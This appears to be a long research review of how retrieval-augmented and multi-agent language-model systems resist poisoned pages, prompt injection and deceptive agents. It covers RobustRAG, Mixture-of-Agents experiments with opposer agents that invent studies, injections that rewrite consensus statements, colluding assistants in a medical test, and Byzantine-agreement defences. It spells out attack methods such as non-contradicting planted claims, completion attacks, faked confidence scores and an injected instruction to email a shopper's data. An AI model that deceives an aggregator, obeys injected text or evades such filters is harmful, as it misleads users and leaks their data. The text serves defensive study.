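The full text also gives the attacker another way to reach the final model. The proof that the selected set is probably clean assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are corrupted and that the checker rarely misses a contradiction between a planted answer and an honest one. An attacker can change the result without contradicting the honest pages, although Shen and colleagues argue otherwise. One of their examples is a company that wants an assistant to include its product, and "K is also a good kettle" doesn't contradict "L is a good kettle".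 If K's page passes the check, everything on it reaches the final model.

Favouring high-ranked pages helps only if the attacker can't reach the top of the search results. In a version that samples from 50 pages according to rank, Mistral 7B's accuracy on recent news was 72% both on clean pages and when the planted page ranked last, but fell to 54% when that page ranked first.

Quan and colleagues' defence, RAGSentinel, measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate encoder model and discards passages whose effect is far from that of the majority. Its proof requires that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned and that the effects of poisoned passages are clearly separate from those of clean ones. When one passage in ten was poisoned, attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time. When four or more in ten were poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than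 the correct one.

Quan and colleagues also designed three attacks against RAGSentinel, including one that selects poisoned text whose effect is close to the majority's. These raised the attack success rate only modestly, such as from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. However, the simulated attacker couldn't query the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave the stronger attack, in which the attacker can, as an open problem. Their default encoder is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed which one a company used could test text against it directly.

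### When counting pages fails

RobustRAG's certificate holds against every attack that stays within its assumptions, so an attacker has to violate one of them. The simplest way is to plant more of the passages. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that useful clean passages must outnumber planted ones, and their guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested a much harsher case. Each question had one passage containing the answer, four irrelevant passages and 20 poisoned ones. RobustRAG with GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 84% of the time and the correct answer 18% of the time (a response could include both). The paper promotes a rival defence, RAGDefender, but RobustRAG would be expected to fail here under its own assumptions.

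RAGDefender removes the passages that most resemble one another, because it treats close agreement as a possible sign of an attack. It cut attack success to 3% in the same test. It might do worse on pages about kettles, because honest shops often copy the manufacturer's description, so it could remove their pages too.

Several pages can also come from a single source. If K's maker runs five review sites, it can have five votes. If honest sites repeat its invented laboratory result, their pages become votes for K too. A developer could group all the pages from one publisher, but would need to know who owns each site.

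The program can't distinguish a true fact that appears on only one page from a planted claim. Suppose L's maker has just recalled it, and one page reports the recall while the other nine still recommend L. The keyword filter removes the report. If the other nine pages had produced no answer, the filter would have kept the report, but it would also have kept a report of an invented recall.

Some questions can be answered only by combining information from several pages. A shopper might ask which kettle's maker offers the longest warranty, when one page lists the makers and another lists their warranties. A model that reads either page alone has to abstain or guess. In the retest by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG answered 55–57% of clean HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 71–76% for the same models without a defence. Attacks also succeeded 19–40% of the time, more often than on the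 other question sets.

Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages. For Mistral 7B, putting three passages in each group removed a seven-point loss of accuracy on recent news. But it left four groups instead of ten, so one planted passage could corrupt a quarter of the answers. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but they didn't test this. An attacker might then need to corrupt the answer to only one of the simpler questions to spoil the final answer.

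The separate calls also take time. Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG. Making ten calls doesn't take ten times as long because each call reads only one passage. Quan and colleagues measured a slowdown of five to seven times. PRA-RAG avoids the separate answers, but the number of sets it compares grows quickly with the number of passages. With Mistral 7B, its response time rose from about 6 seconds for eight passages to about 68 for 16. Sampling 200 of the sets reduced the time for 16 passages to about 11 seconds.

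### Why the certificate doesn't cover tool calls

RobustRAG's certificate covers the text of the final answer, not anything a model does while producing it. If each of the ten calls can send emails as well as read a page, the call that reads K's page could follow an instruction to send the shopper's order history to K's maker. The other nine calls would outvote its choice of kettle, but only after the email had been sent. Xiang and colleagues mention a similar theft of a user's search history as an example of prompt injection, but they score only the answers in their tests.

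A developer can avoid this by giving no tools to the calls that read the pages, so that only the combined answer can lead to an action. Even then, the certificate covers only one question and one set of passages. An agent often uses one answer to decide what to search for next, and the attacker may control more of the pages that the next search returns. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences in RAG, lists agents that use retrieval among the field's open challenges.

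A program could count votes on a proposed action as it would count votes on a kettle, provided that each vote came from a different source. This suits a purchase based on ten reviews. But when a user asks an agent to carry out the request in a particular email, that email is the only source, so there are no votes from clean sources to outweigh an injection in it.

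## One model that writes a single answer from many outputs

A vote limits how much each model's output counts, but no rule does this when a model combines drafts. Suppose five models each write a paragraph recommending a kettle, and a sixth combines them. If one of the five reads an injected instruction on kettle K's page, it can pass on that instruction, cite tests that never took place, or claim that the other four paragraphs are out of date. A developer can tell the sixth model to weigh the paragraphs equally, but that instruction is only more text in its input and doesn't enforce equal weighting.

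### Mixture-of-Agents

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a widely copied design for this kind of synthesis. It arranges models in layers:

1. Each model in the first layer answers the user's question on its own.
2. A program joins these answers to the original question and adds an instruction to "synthesize these responses into a single, high-quality response".
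3. Each model in the second layer receives all of this text and writes a new answer.
4. The program repeats the last two steps for any further layers. The last layer has only one model, and its answer goes to the user.

An answer from the first layer is therefore included in the input to every model in the second layer, and parts of it can reach the last model by several routes.

Several of the combined outputs can come from the same model. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the method to writing code for hardware, distinguishes a version that mixes different models from one that samples a single strong model several times. It cites an analysis that found the quality of the answers affected performance more than their diversity did. A developer who chooses the single-model version for that reason gives up whatever protection different models offer against an injection that reaches all of them.

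### One deceptive agent among seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when one of the models works against the others. They used seven places in a 3-3-1 arrangement:

```
question → 3 agents → 3 agents → aggregator → final answer
```

Their first task used 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The honest agents received the passage and the correct answer, and had to write explanations that pointed towards the answer without stating it. The aggregator saw the question and the second layer's explanations, but not the passage.

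Wolf and colleagues replaced some of the honest agents with two kinds of deceptive agent. A promoter received a wrong answer marked as correct and argued for it, with no indication that it was wrong. An opposer had instructions to justify the wrong answer and argue against the correct one, even if this meant departing from the passage. The promoter resembles a model that has accepted poisoned content as true, while the opposer is closer to a model that an injection has turned against its task.

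In the worst case with a single deceptive agent, accuracy fell to 44.3%. Each agent had seen only part of the passage, and the deceptive agent, an opposer in the second layer, wrote its explanation without reading the first layer's answers. The aggregator, Mixtral 8x22B, chose the opposer's answer on about half the questions. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no explanations, so one opposer cancelled most of the benefit of the other five agents.

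Wolf and colleagues report accuracy without the opposer as 92.8% in their main text and 97.2% in an appendix. This probably explains why they describe the loss in accuracy as 48.5 points in one place and 53 in another.

The missing part of the passage accounts for little of the loss in accuracy. When Wolf and colleagues removed the opposer's explanation, the aggregator was 89.4% accurate with the other two, much better than with all three.

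In a vote, the two honest agents in the second layer would have outvoted the opposer on every question, because they knew the correct answer. With one model writing the final answer, the opposer decided about half the results. This comparison makes voting look better than it usually would, because the experiment didn't allow honest agents to name the answer and most real agents don't receive it in advance.

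The collapse to 44.3% required several conditions at once. Each row of this table has one opposer in the second layer:

| Aggregator | Passage | Opposer reads first layer | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Whole | Yes | 99.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole | Yes | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole | Yes | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Split | Yes | 97.2% | 80.2% |
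| Llama 3.1 70B | Split | No | 97.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Split | No | 92.8% or 97.2% | 44.3% |

With Llama 70B, splitting the passage lowered accuracy by about eight points, and an opposer that didn't read the honest answers lowered it by another 12. Replacing Llama with Mixtral lowered it by 24 more. A promoter did much less harm than an opposer. With Llama 70B and the whole passage, one promoter lowered accuracy by only a point, to 96.4%.

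Giving each model its own sources can help or hurt. It helps RobustRAG by limiting how many answers a planted page can corrupt. In Wolf and colleagues' test, one agent was corrupted whether or not the passage was split, and splitting it left the honest agents less able to contradict that agent.

### Position and aggregator size

Wolf and colleagues tested whether later layers correct errors from earlier ones. They placed three opposers in either the first or the second layer, with the whole passage available and Llama 70B as the aggregator.

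With the opposers in the first layer, the aggregator's accuracy was 23.2%, well below the 46.2% it scored with no explanations. The three honest agents in the second layer had the passage and the correct answer, but they were also told to take the earlier explanations into account. Their rewriting left in enough of the deception to cause the drop.

With the opposers in the second layer, accuracy was 64.2%, even though the aggregator received no answers directly from honest agents. These opposers had read the first layer's honest answers, which apparently made their own arguments less misleading. When Wolf and colleagues withheld those answers, accuracy fell to 9.0%. An agent that disregards the others is therefore most dangerous in the last layer before the aggregator, while deception that starts earlier can spread through honest agents.

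Larger aggregators resisted a single opposer better in the reading task, as the table shows. Size helped less as opposers were added. With three opposers among the six agents, two of them in the first layer, accuracy was 23% for the 8B model, 39% for the 70B and 43% for the 405B. With six opposers, no model exceeded 9%.

### Open-ended answers

Wolf and colleagues' second task was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is adjusted for length. The system's win rate was 49.2% when all the agents were honest and 37.9% when the Llama 405B agent in the second layer was deceptive. The lower rate is about the same as the 38.1% that Llama 70B, the aggregator, scores without any other agents.

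This aggregator could have answered most of the questions on its own, and it was warned that some of the responses might be "biased or incorrect". The deceptive agent was told to argue that the earlier responses were wrong, and it could invent research to support its case.

A larger aggregator reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. With Mixtral as the deceptive agent, the win rate fell by 6.2 points when the aggregator had 8 billion parameters and by 4.5 points when it had either 70 or 405 billion. The win rate also doesn't capture all of the harm, since an answer can beat GPT-4's and still contain a planted claim.

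Two of the printed examples show how such claims survive. In one, a user asked what soil suits a cactus. Two agents recommended soil that drains well, while the deceptive agent cited invented studies in favour of clay and silt. The aggregator presented the false claim as one side of a debate, attributed it to recent research and suggested adding some clay as a compromise.

In the other example, a user had 12 eggs, dropped two and ate five. The deceptive agent argued that 5.8 eggs remained, partly by citing an invented study of how much of a dropped egg is usable. The aggregator correctly answered five but mentioned the study as though it existed. A scorer who checked only the number would count this as a complete success. A vote on the number would have removed the invented study as well.

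### Filtering the drafts

Wolf and colleagues propose four defences. Their paper's title refers to the election of Venice's doge, which alternated between votes and random draws to limit the power of any one family. The first defence borrows that idea:

- **Dropout and vote:** The aggregator answers from every possible combination of the second layer's explanations, and a program takes the most common answer.
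- **Dropout and cluster:** The aggregator produces the same set of answers, but a program sorts them into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings. It discards the smaller group, and the aggregator writes a final answer from the rest.
- **Cluster and filter:** A program sorts the original explanations into two groups and discards the smaller one before the aggregator reads anything.
- **Cluster and prompt:** The aggregator receives all the explanations, along with a note of which group each belongs to.

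They tested these against one opposer that ignored the other agents, with the passage split:

| Defence | Accuracy, Mixtral 8x22B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 69% |
| Cluster and prompt | 55% | 77% |
| Dropout and vote | 61% | 82% |
| Dropout and cluster | 80% | 90% |
| Cluster and filter | 82% | 90% |

Dropout with voting is weak partly because the opposer's explanation appears in four of the seven combinations that three explanations can form. If it misleads the aggregator in all four, the wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

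Wolf and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct result as 1 − p³, where p is the chance that the opposer misleads the aggregator when at least one honest explanation is also present. If p were 50%, the vote would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with the 61% they measured with Mixtral. But the formula assumes the three mixed combinations fail independently, although all three contain the same misleading text. It also assumes honest explanations always produce the right answer, even though each honest agent had read only part of the passage.

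Filtering works much better than labelling the groups because it keeps discarded explanations out of the aggregator's input, while labelling leaves the misleading text there. Accuracy with filtering was 82%, close to the 89.4% that Mixtral reached when Wolf and colleagues removed the opposer themselves. The program must therefore have discarded the opposer's explanation on most questions, probably more than four out of five.

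On AlpacaEval, dropout with clustering and direct filtering both restored the win rate to about 50%, the level of the honest system. Direct filtering takes less compute because it calls the aggregator only once.

The filter relies on the outlier being the dishonest explanation. Sorting three different explanations into two groups normally leaves one on its own, so the filter discards it even if all three are honest. If two of the three agents repeat the same planted claim, the filter discards the honest explanation. An injection on a page that all the agents read can easily produce that majority. Like other rules that tolerate only a limited number of compromised members, the filter fails when an attacker compromises more than that number.

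RAGDefender, the retrieval defence that removes passages resembling one another, assumes the opposite. Each assumption fits its own test, since Wolf and colleagues had one deceptive agent among honest ones, while most of the passages in RAGDefender's test were poisoned. A developer who doesn't know how many inputs an attacker controls can't tell whether to discard the inputs that agree or the ones that differ.

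An attacker could also try to make a draft look like the others. The opposers in the defence tests hadn't read the honest explanations, which made the opposers more persuasive but may also have made them easier to separate. A draft about kettles could agree with the rest on price, capacity and noise, and differ only in a sentence addressed to the aggregator, so an embedding of the whole draft might hardly change.

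### Deceptive agents and injected agents

Wolf and colleagues' agents deceived because their prompts told them to or because they received a wrong answer marked as correct, not because they had read an injection. This setup probably exaggerates the danger, since a real injection must first work on a member of the group, and many fail to. But the deceptive agents tried to persuade the aggregator and didn't give it commands, so the setup may also understate the danger.

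The reading task also made the aggregator unusually dependent on the other agents, because it couldn't check their claims against the passage. The AlpacaEval results partly address this concern. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer aggregators might discount an implausible draft more reliably.

More recent tests mostly keep the same protocol. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces between 20% and 80% of its agents with agents told to lie. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), a method that learns which agents should communicate, tests OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with one deliberately wrong agent out of three. Accuracy on a set of exam questions fell by 2.9 points with its own method, from 92.9% to 90.0%, and by up to 10 points with earlier methods. These figures are all multiples of one seventieth. If the test had only 70 questions,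 the 2.9-point and 10-point drops differ by five answers.

To test this directly, researchers could plant an injection on a page that one agent reads and let that agent write its draft normally. They could then record whether the injection got into the draft and, separately, whether it affected the final answer. A single success rate for the whole system wouldn't show whether the aggregator resisted the injection or never received it.

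### Consensus statements from several people

Experiments in digital democracy test more directly whether one contributor can inject instructions into a synthesis. People write their opinions on a policy question, and a model drafts a statement of their common ground. The contributors are people instead of models, but the combining step is the same, and any contributor can write to the model directly.

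Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, took opinions from a 2023 British deliberation experiment with groups of three to six participants. The researchers replaced one participant's opinion with an injection and had Llama 3.1 8B write the consensus statement. A classifier then labelled the statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. An attack succeeded if this label differed from the one given without the injection.

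The injection always supported the same side as the participant it replaced, so a program that counted one stance per participant would have recorded the same totals before and after the attack. Any change in the verdict therefore came from something other than the number of participants on each side.

Gudiño and colleagues compared ignore attacks, which told the model to ignore its task, with what they call completion attacks, which first imitated a finished answer and then gave a new task. Among attacks arguing against the policy, ignore attacks changed 28.7% of verdicts and completion attacks changed 46.3%. Ignore attacks in favour of the policy changed 25.7%. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the rates for the four combinations of attack type and position ranged from 24.6% to 34.0%, and completion attacks were again more effective.

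Attacks changed the result most easily when the disagreement was close. Completion attacks against a policy turned 64.2% of agreeing statements and 95.8% of ambiguous statements into disagreeing ones. Direct commands and claims that no agreement was possible generally worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics.

A changed verdict doesn't always mean the attacker got the desired result. "Ignore" attacks against a policy moved 76.4% of ambiguous statements towards agreement, the opposite of their aim. The success rate includes these cases because it counts any effect of the injection, intended or not.

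Adding more participants didn't weaken the attack much. Gudiño and colleagues also simulated party statements from 5 to 40 comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates. A single injection changed 20% to 26% of verdicts and remained effective with more than 30 contributors. By comparison, one person in 30 could change the result of a plain vote only if it was nearly tied.

Some verdicts may have changed because the model was poor at identifying the majority view. Without any attack, 35% of Llama's statements conflicted with the majority of participants. Gudiño and colleagues excluded those cases, but a model this unreliable might also change its verdict after a harmless edit.

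### Training the model to count

Gudiño and colleagues tried to make the model more robust through preference training, using pairs of statements in which the preferred one was written without an injection present and the other with one. For Llama, this reduced the success rate of completion attacks against a policy from 46.3% to 19.4%, and reduced the rate for ignore attacks to between 19.5% and 21.2%. Even after training, completion attacks turned 45.8% of ambiguous statements into disagreement. GPT-4.1 Nano barely improved, and its rates after training were 26.2% to 28.3%.

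*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), extended the work to seven models. Ambiguous statements were more vulnerable than clear ones in every model. In nearly all of them, attacks favouring right-wing unionist parties changed more verdicts than attacks favouring left-wing pro-independence parties.

The thesis then adds three defences to Llama 3.1 8B, one after another:

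| Defences in place | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector that deletes suspected injections | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to apply majority rule | 20.2% |

The undefended rate is higher than in the 2025 study, which used a different sample of questions, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

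The detector caught 99.3% of the injections and flagged no genuine opinions. Yet 47.7% of verdicts still changed after it replaced the injections with a note saying that the opinion had been deleted. The injected text can have caused almost none of these changes. This suggests that much of the original 57.9% also came from the model's difficulty in combining opinions, and that deleting an injection doesn't restore the answer the model would have given without it.

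For the structured opinions, a classifier labels each person's stance and a second model summarises their reasons in bullet points. The final defence, which brought the largest improvement, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to list every stance and work out the majority before writing the statement. Giving a model without this training a calculator to tally the stances also brought a large improvement, reducing the rate to 29.6%.

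Both of these methods restore a form of voting to synthesis. A developer could go further and have an ordinary program determine the verdict by counting the labels, leaving the model to write only the explanation. An injection might still distort the explanation or cause the classifier to assign a wrong label, but it couldn't change how the program counts.

The full defence altered about 15% of verdicts even when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers could study a published detector and write text to evade it, and that the tests cover only a narrow set of readable injections. The 99.3% detection rate therefore applies to attackers who haven't adapted to the detector.

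### When planted answers agree

A synthesising model can also go wrong because several planted drafts support one another. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025), a model acting as a doctor received advice from four assistants. All four were instructed to recommend the same wrong treatment, and they justified it with vague references to new protocols and safety concerns.

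Bashir and colleagues tested three versions of the doctor on 50 clinical questions, using Llama 3.3 70B. The first followed a fixed rule to accept the assistants' recommendation if more than three agreed, and it failed every time. The second was told to respect the majority and the third to reason independently, and each failed 98% of the time.

The scoring makes it hard to tell how strongly the last result supports the idea that models defer to apparent consensus. It counted any departure from the guideline answer as a successful attack, including a different dose or frequency. Bashir and colleagues note that the independent doctor often made dosage errors even when it named the right medicine. In a preliminary test on single questions, the independent doctor also failed with only two assistants, while the doctor told to follow the majority did not. That pattern suggests ordinary dosage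 errors more than social pressure. The results table has no row for a doctor working without assistants, which would help to separate the two explanations.

The doctor told to respect the majority provides the clearest evidence of deference. In the preliminary test, it resisted two colluding assistants but gave in to four or six, with both Llama and Grok 4 Fast. In one printed example, it recalled the correct guideline and then set it aside because the assistants agreed. Because its instructions favoured consensus, the test is weak evidence of how often an aggregator without such instructions would defer. Promptfoo's *Healthcare Adversarial Consensus*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, lists no independent reproduction of the experiment.

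Bashir and colleagues also added a verifier that checked the doctor's prescription against clinical guidelines and corrected it. The attack then failed on all 50 questions. The correct answers to the questions also came from trusted guidelines, so the verifier could reliably find them whatever the assistants recommended. This safeguard is sensible for prescriptions, but a shopper comparing kettles has no equivalent guideline.

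A single planted claim can also produce agreement, without several colluding agents. Promptfoo's *Cascading Agent False Consensus* describes systems in which agents repeatedly reuse one another's text without recording where each claim came from. One falsehood can then appear in several agents' outputs and look like independent confirmation. This could happen in Mixture-of-Agents, because every second-layer agent reads the same first-layer answers. If one first-layer agent repeats the invented laboratory test from K's page, three second-layer drafts may mention it. The aggregator would then receive the claim from three apparent sources, and a majority filter would keep all three.

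## Agreement rules for groups with a limited number of compromised models

Votes and draft filters stop working once an attacker controls enough members of a group. Computer scientists have studied how many members this takes since around 1980, when they were designing networks that had to keep working if some machines failed or came under an enemy's control. They call a member Byzantine if it may send anything to anyone, including different messages to different members. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors.

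In the classical result, n members can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than n/3 of them are Byzantine. This limit applies when members don't sign their messages, which lets one member misreport what another told it.

### Why the limit is one third

Suppose one model reads the kettle reviews and sends its choice to a second and a third model, which then compare what they received. The second received "L", but the third reports "K". The second would get the same messages whether the first sent two different choices or the third misreported what it received, so it cannot tell which model is compromised. One Byzantine member out of three is therefore enough to prevent reliable agreement.

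A fourth member solves the problem. The reader reports to three models, each model passes its report on to the other two, and each takes the most common of the three reports. If one of the three passes on a false report, the other two each still have two true reports and one false one. If the reader is the compromised member, the other three all end up with the same three reports and so make the same choice. A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members this way, with an extra round of messages, but not three.

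The one-third limit doesn't apply to many groups of language models. If a developer's own program collects and counts the votes, no model can send different messages to different members, and an uncompromised majority is enough. The limit matters more when models run by different companies exchange unsigned messages directly.

The members can also agree on something false. The classical result ensures that the honest members agree on one value and that, if the reader is honest, this is the value it sent. If the invented laboratory test on K's page misleads an honest reader into reporting K, the protocol, working as designed, will lead the other honest members to agree on K.

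### Weighting members by confidence

Researchers have adapted these protocols to language models by using the models' ability to judge answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a method called CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident members:

1. Each member answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Either the member states the score itself, or a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations.
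2. Each member looks at its neighbours' answers and adopts one with a higher score than its own.
3. A program picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

An attacker can manipulate the stated confidence score. If six honest members choose L with a confidence of 0.95 and one attacker chooses K with a confidence of 1, all six switch to K in the second step. L would have won a plain vote by six to one.

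The classifier is harder to fool because a member can't directly control its activations. But if an outside company runs the member, the classifier depends on that company to report the activations honestly. A model misled by a planted claim might also have activations that indicate confidence in it. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it did so about 85% of the time on school mathematics.

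### Letting other members judge the answers

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker models answer separately and separate evaluator models score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move this point much less than they would move an average. The models sign their messages, and the design assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

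Jo and Park tested the scoring on one example with eight honest evaluators. They added dishonest evaluators that gave full marks to a malicious worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the malicious one, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The honest scores varied widely, which gave the dishonest ones more influence. With only one dishonest evaluator, one wrong answer received 83 out of 100 and one correct answer only 56.

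The attacker can also manipulate the text that the evaluators read. Each evaluator receives all the workers' answers in a single input, so an instruction in one answer could affect the scores that every evaluator gives the others. Jo and Park's malicious workers only inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, and Jo and Park acknowledge that these answers were easy to recognise. A draft that cited K's invented laboratory test in sober language would be harder to mark down.

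*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts W-MSR, an older method for machines that exchange numbers, such as sensor readings. In W-MSR, each machine discards up to F of the highest readings above its own and up to F of the lowest below it, then averages the rest. Written answers have no natural order, so in the paper's version, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each member first scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers among those that score below its own, then rewrites its answer using the ones that remain. Members repeat this process for several rounds.

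An attacker gains nothing by claiming to be certain, because the receiver does the scoring. Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven where every member heard from all the others. The attackers sent a weak model's answers with a stated confidence of 1. In the first three rows of the table, the groups had one attacker and two weak but honest members. In the last row, they had three attackers. All the figures are for the four strong members.

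| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT, before and after | SAC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC did far better, but the strong members were still slightly less accurate in the group than on their own in all four tests. Weak members often improved, which is a reason to use the method when nobody knows in advance which members are strong.

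The attack was also one that SAC is designed to disregard. Lee and colleagues didn't test answers written to earn a high score from the member that receives them, which is what an attacker who knew the method would try. Their proof ensures that each answer a member keeps has at least as high a score from that member as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable member, but a persuasive falsehood can also score well. As in DecentLLMs, the member scores all the answers in one prompt, so an injection in one answer could change the scores of the others.

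### Accurate groups and groups that never decide

Zheng and colleagues report that groups remained accurate on school mathematics when six of their seven members were malicious, far beyond the one-third limit. Groups of GPT models using CP-WBFT gave the correct final answer to 90% to 100% of questions.

However, the "malicious" members were an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, that had not been told to mislead anyone. They had the same instruction as the honest member, GPT-4o-mini, to be helpful and solve the problem step by step, and they were often right. Across the mathematics tests with these models, an average of four to five of the seven members had the correct answer before exchanging any messages, so a plain majority vote might have done nearly as well.

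The version with the classifier chose the correct answer every time in a harder test, where only one member in seven, Llama 3.1 8B, was right at the start. But each test used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues had picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The version with stated confidence also did much worse on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. The group responded appropriately to only 20% to 40% of them.

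Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found almost the opposite. Each of their agents started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the honest members' starting numbers within 50 rounds. No number was better than any other. In 600 runs without attackers, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time, with groups of four succeeding in 47% of runs and groups of 16 in 33%. With the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, merely mentioning that attackers might be present lowered success from 75% to 59%.

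Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest agents. The success rate fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They rarely agreed on a bad value.

This doesn't show that steering a group is hard, because Berdoz and colleagues told the attackers that they would win if time ran out, which gave them little reason to push for a particular number. The stopping rule also helped the attackers, since it required votes from two-thirds of all members. In a group of 12 with four attackers, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the attackers didn't, so a single hesitant agent could keep the game going. The attackers also had to send everyone the same message, which makes them weaker than classical Byzantine members.

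Much of the difference between the results probably comes from the tasks. A capable model can solve a school mathematics problem alone and can reject a wrong answer by checking the working. In the number game, an agent can't work out by itself which number to choose, so it can succeed only by coordinating with the others. The two studies also used different models and very different attackers, so neither result shows how many compromised models a group can tolerate in general.

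A question about kettles is unlike both tasks. It may have a right answer, but a model has to rely on documents, because it can't work out by reasoning whether K won a laboratory test or L's maker has issued a recall. If six members repeat an invented test result and the seventh hasn't read about it, there is no reasoning for the seventh to check. The tolerance that Zheng and colleagues found on mathematics therefore may not extend to questions that can be answered only from outside documents.

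### Groups whose members do different jobs

In an agreement protocol, several members work on the same question and compare results, but many real groups divide the work instead. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of four agents with separate roles. In its legal group, one agent does research, one analyses cases, one drafts documents and one checks compliance.

In one attack, a Byzantine agent gave false or nonsensical output or sabotaged its tools. The attack succeeded in 20% to 70% of attempts across ten models and three ways of organising the group in the AutoGen framework. One faulty member in four is within the classical limit, but the group is still unprotected because no other agent does the same job and could outvote the faulty one.

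Colluding agents succeeded less often, at rates of 0% to 34% in the full results, although the paper's text gives 2% to 16%. This doesn't mean that two compromised agents are safer than one, because in several cases one colluding agent completed its harmful task and the other didn't, which lowered the score. Indirect prompt injection, which required no compromised agent at the start, succeeded 27% of the time on average when a central agent directed the work and 56% when the agents took fixed turns.

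### How one error becomes a false consensus

The number of compromised members can also grow while a group works. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) studies how a single false claim spreads as agents reuse one another's text. It counts an agent as having adopted the claim if the agent's output states or depends on it. It defines a false consensus as one in which the share of such agents stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

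In their model, each neighbour that holds the claim has a probability β of passing it on in each round. If k neighbours hold it, the chance that an agent adopts it is:

```
1 − (1 − β)ᵏ
```

For groups in which all the agents talk to one another, the best-fitting β was 0.37. This means one neighbour convinces an agent 37% of the time, and three neighbours do so 75% of the time, even if all three got the claim from the same source. Agents seldom dropped the claim once they had accepted it, with a fitted recovery rate of 2.5% per round.

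In six popular frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in groups with a reviewer or quality checker. In the two frameworks where a central agent directs the rest, an error that started with that agent reached the whole group, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of it.

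An outside attacker usually can't edit an agent's instructions, so Xie and colleagues also planted false claims through ordinary messages. Plainly stated claims spread to the final result less than 12% of the time in nearly all the tests. When the same claims appealed to authority or fear, because they were made to look like company policy or an urgent security fix, they succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

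Checking claims before they spread can help. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict the confirmed ones, and it either labels new claims as unverified or checks them against outside evidence. They report that this kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. K's invented test result might not contradict any confirmed claim, so the outcome would depend on the outside evidence or on whether later agents heeded the label.

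### When one document reaches every member

Agreement rules that assume a limited number of compromised members make sense when an attacker has to take over machines one by one. They are less useful when every machine runs the same faulty software, because one flaw can compromise them all. A page that all the models read creates the same problem. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so one edit to K's page can raise the number of compromised members from zero to seven.

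Suppose the page hijacks each of seven models 10% of the time. The number of compromised models then exceeds the classical limit of two in about 2.6% of cases if the models fail independently, and in 10% if they always fail together.

None of the three adaptations would help once every member that answers the question recommends K. In CP-WBFT, K is the only answer that can win, whatever confidence the members state. In DecentLLMs, even evaluators that have never read the page can only choose among answers that recommend K. SAC discards the lowest-scoring neighbours, but the remaining ones also chose K. The group agrees quickly, and no member has misreported its answer or confidence.

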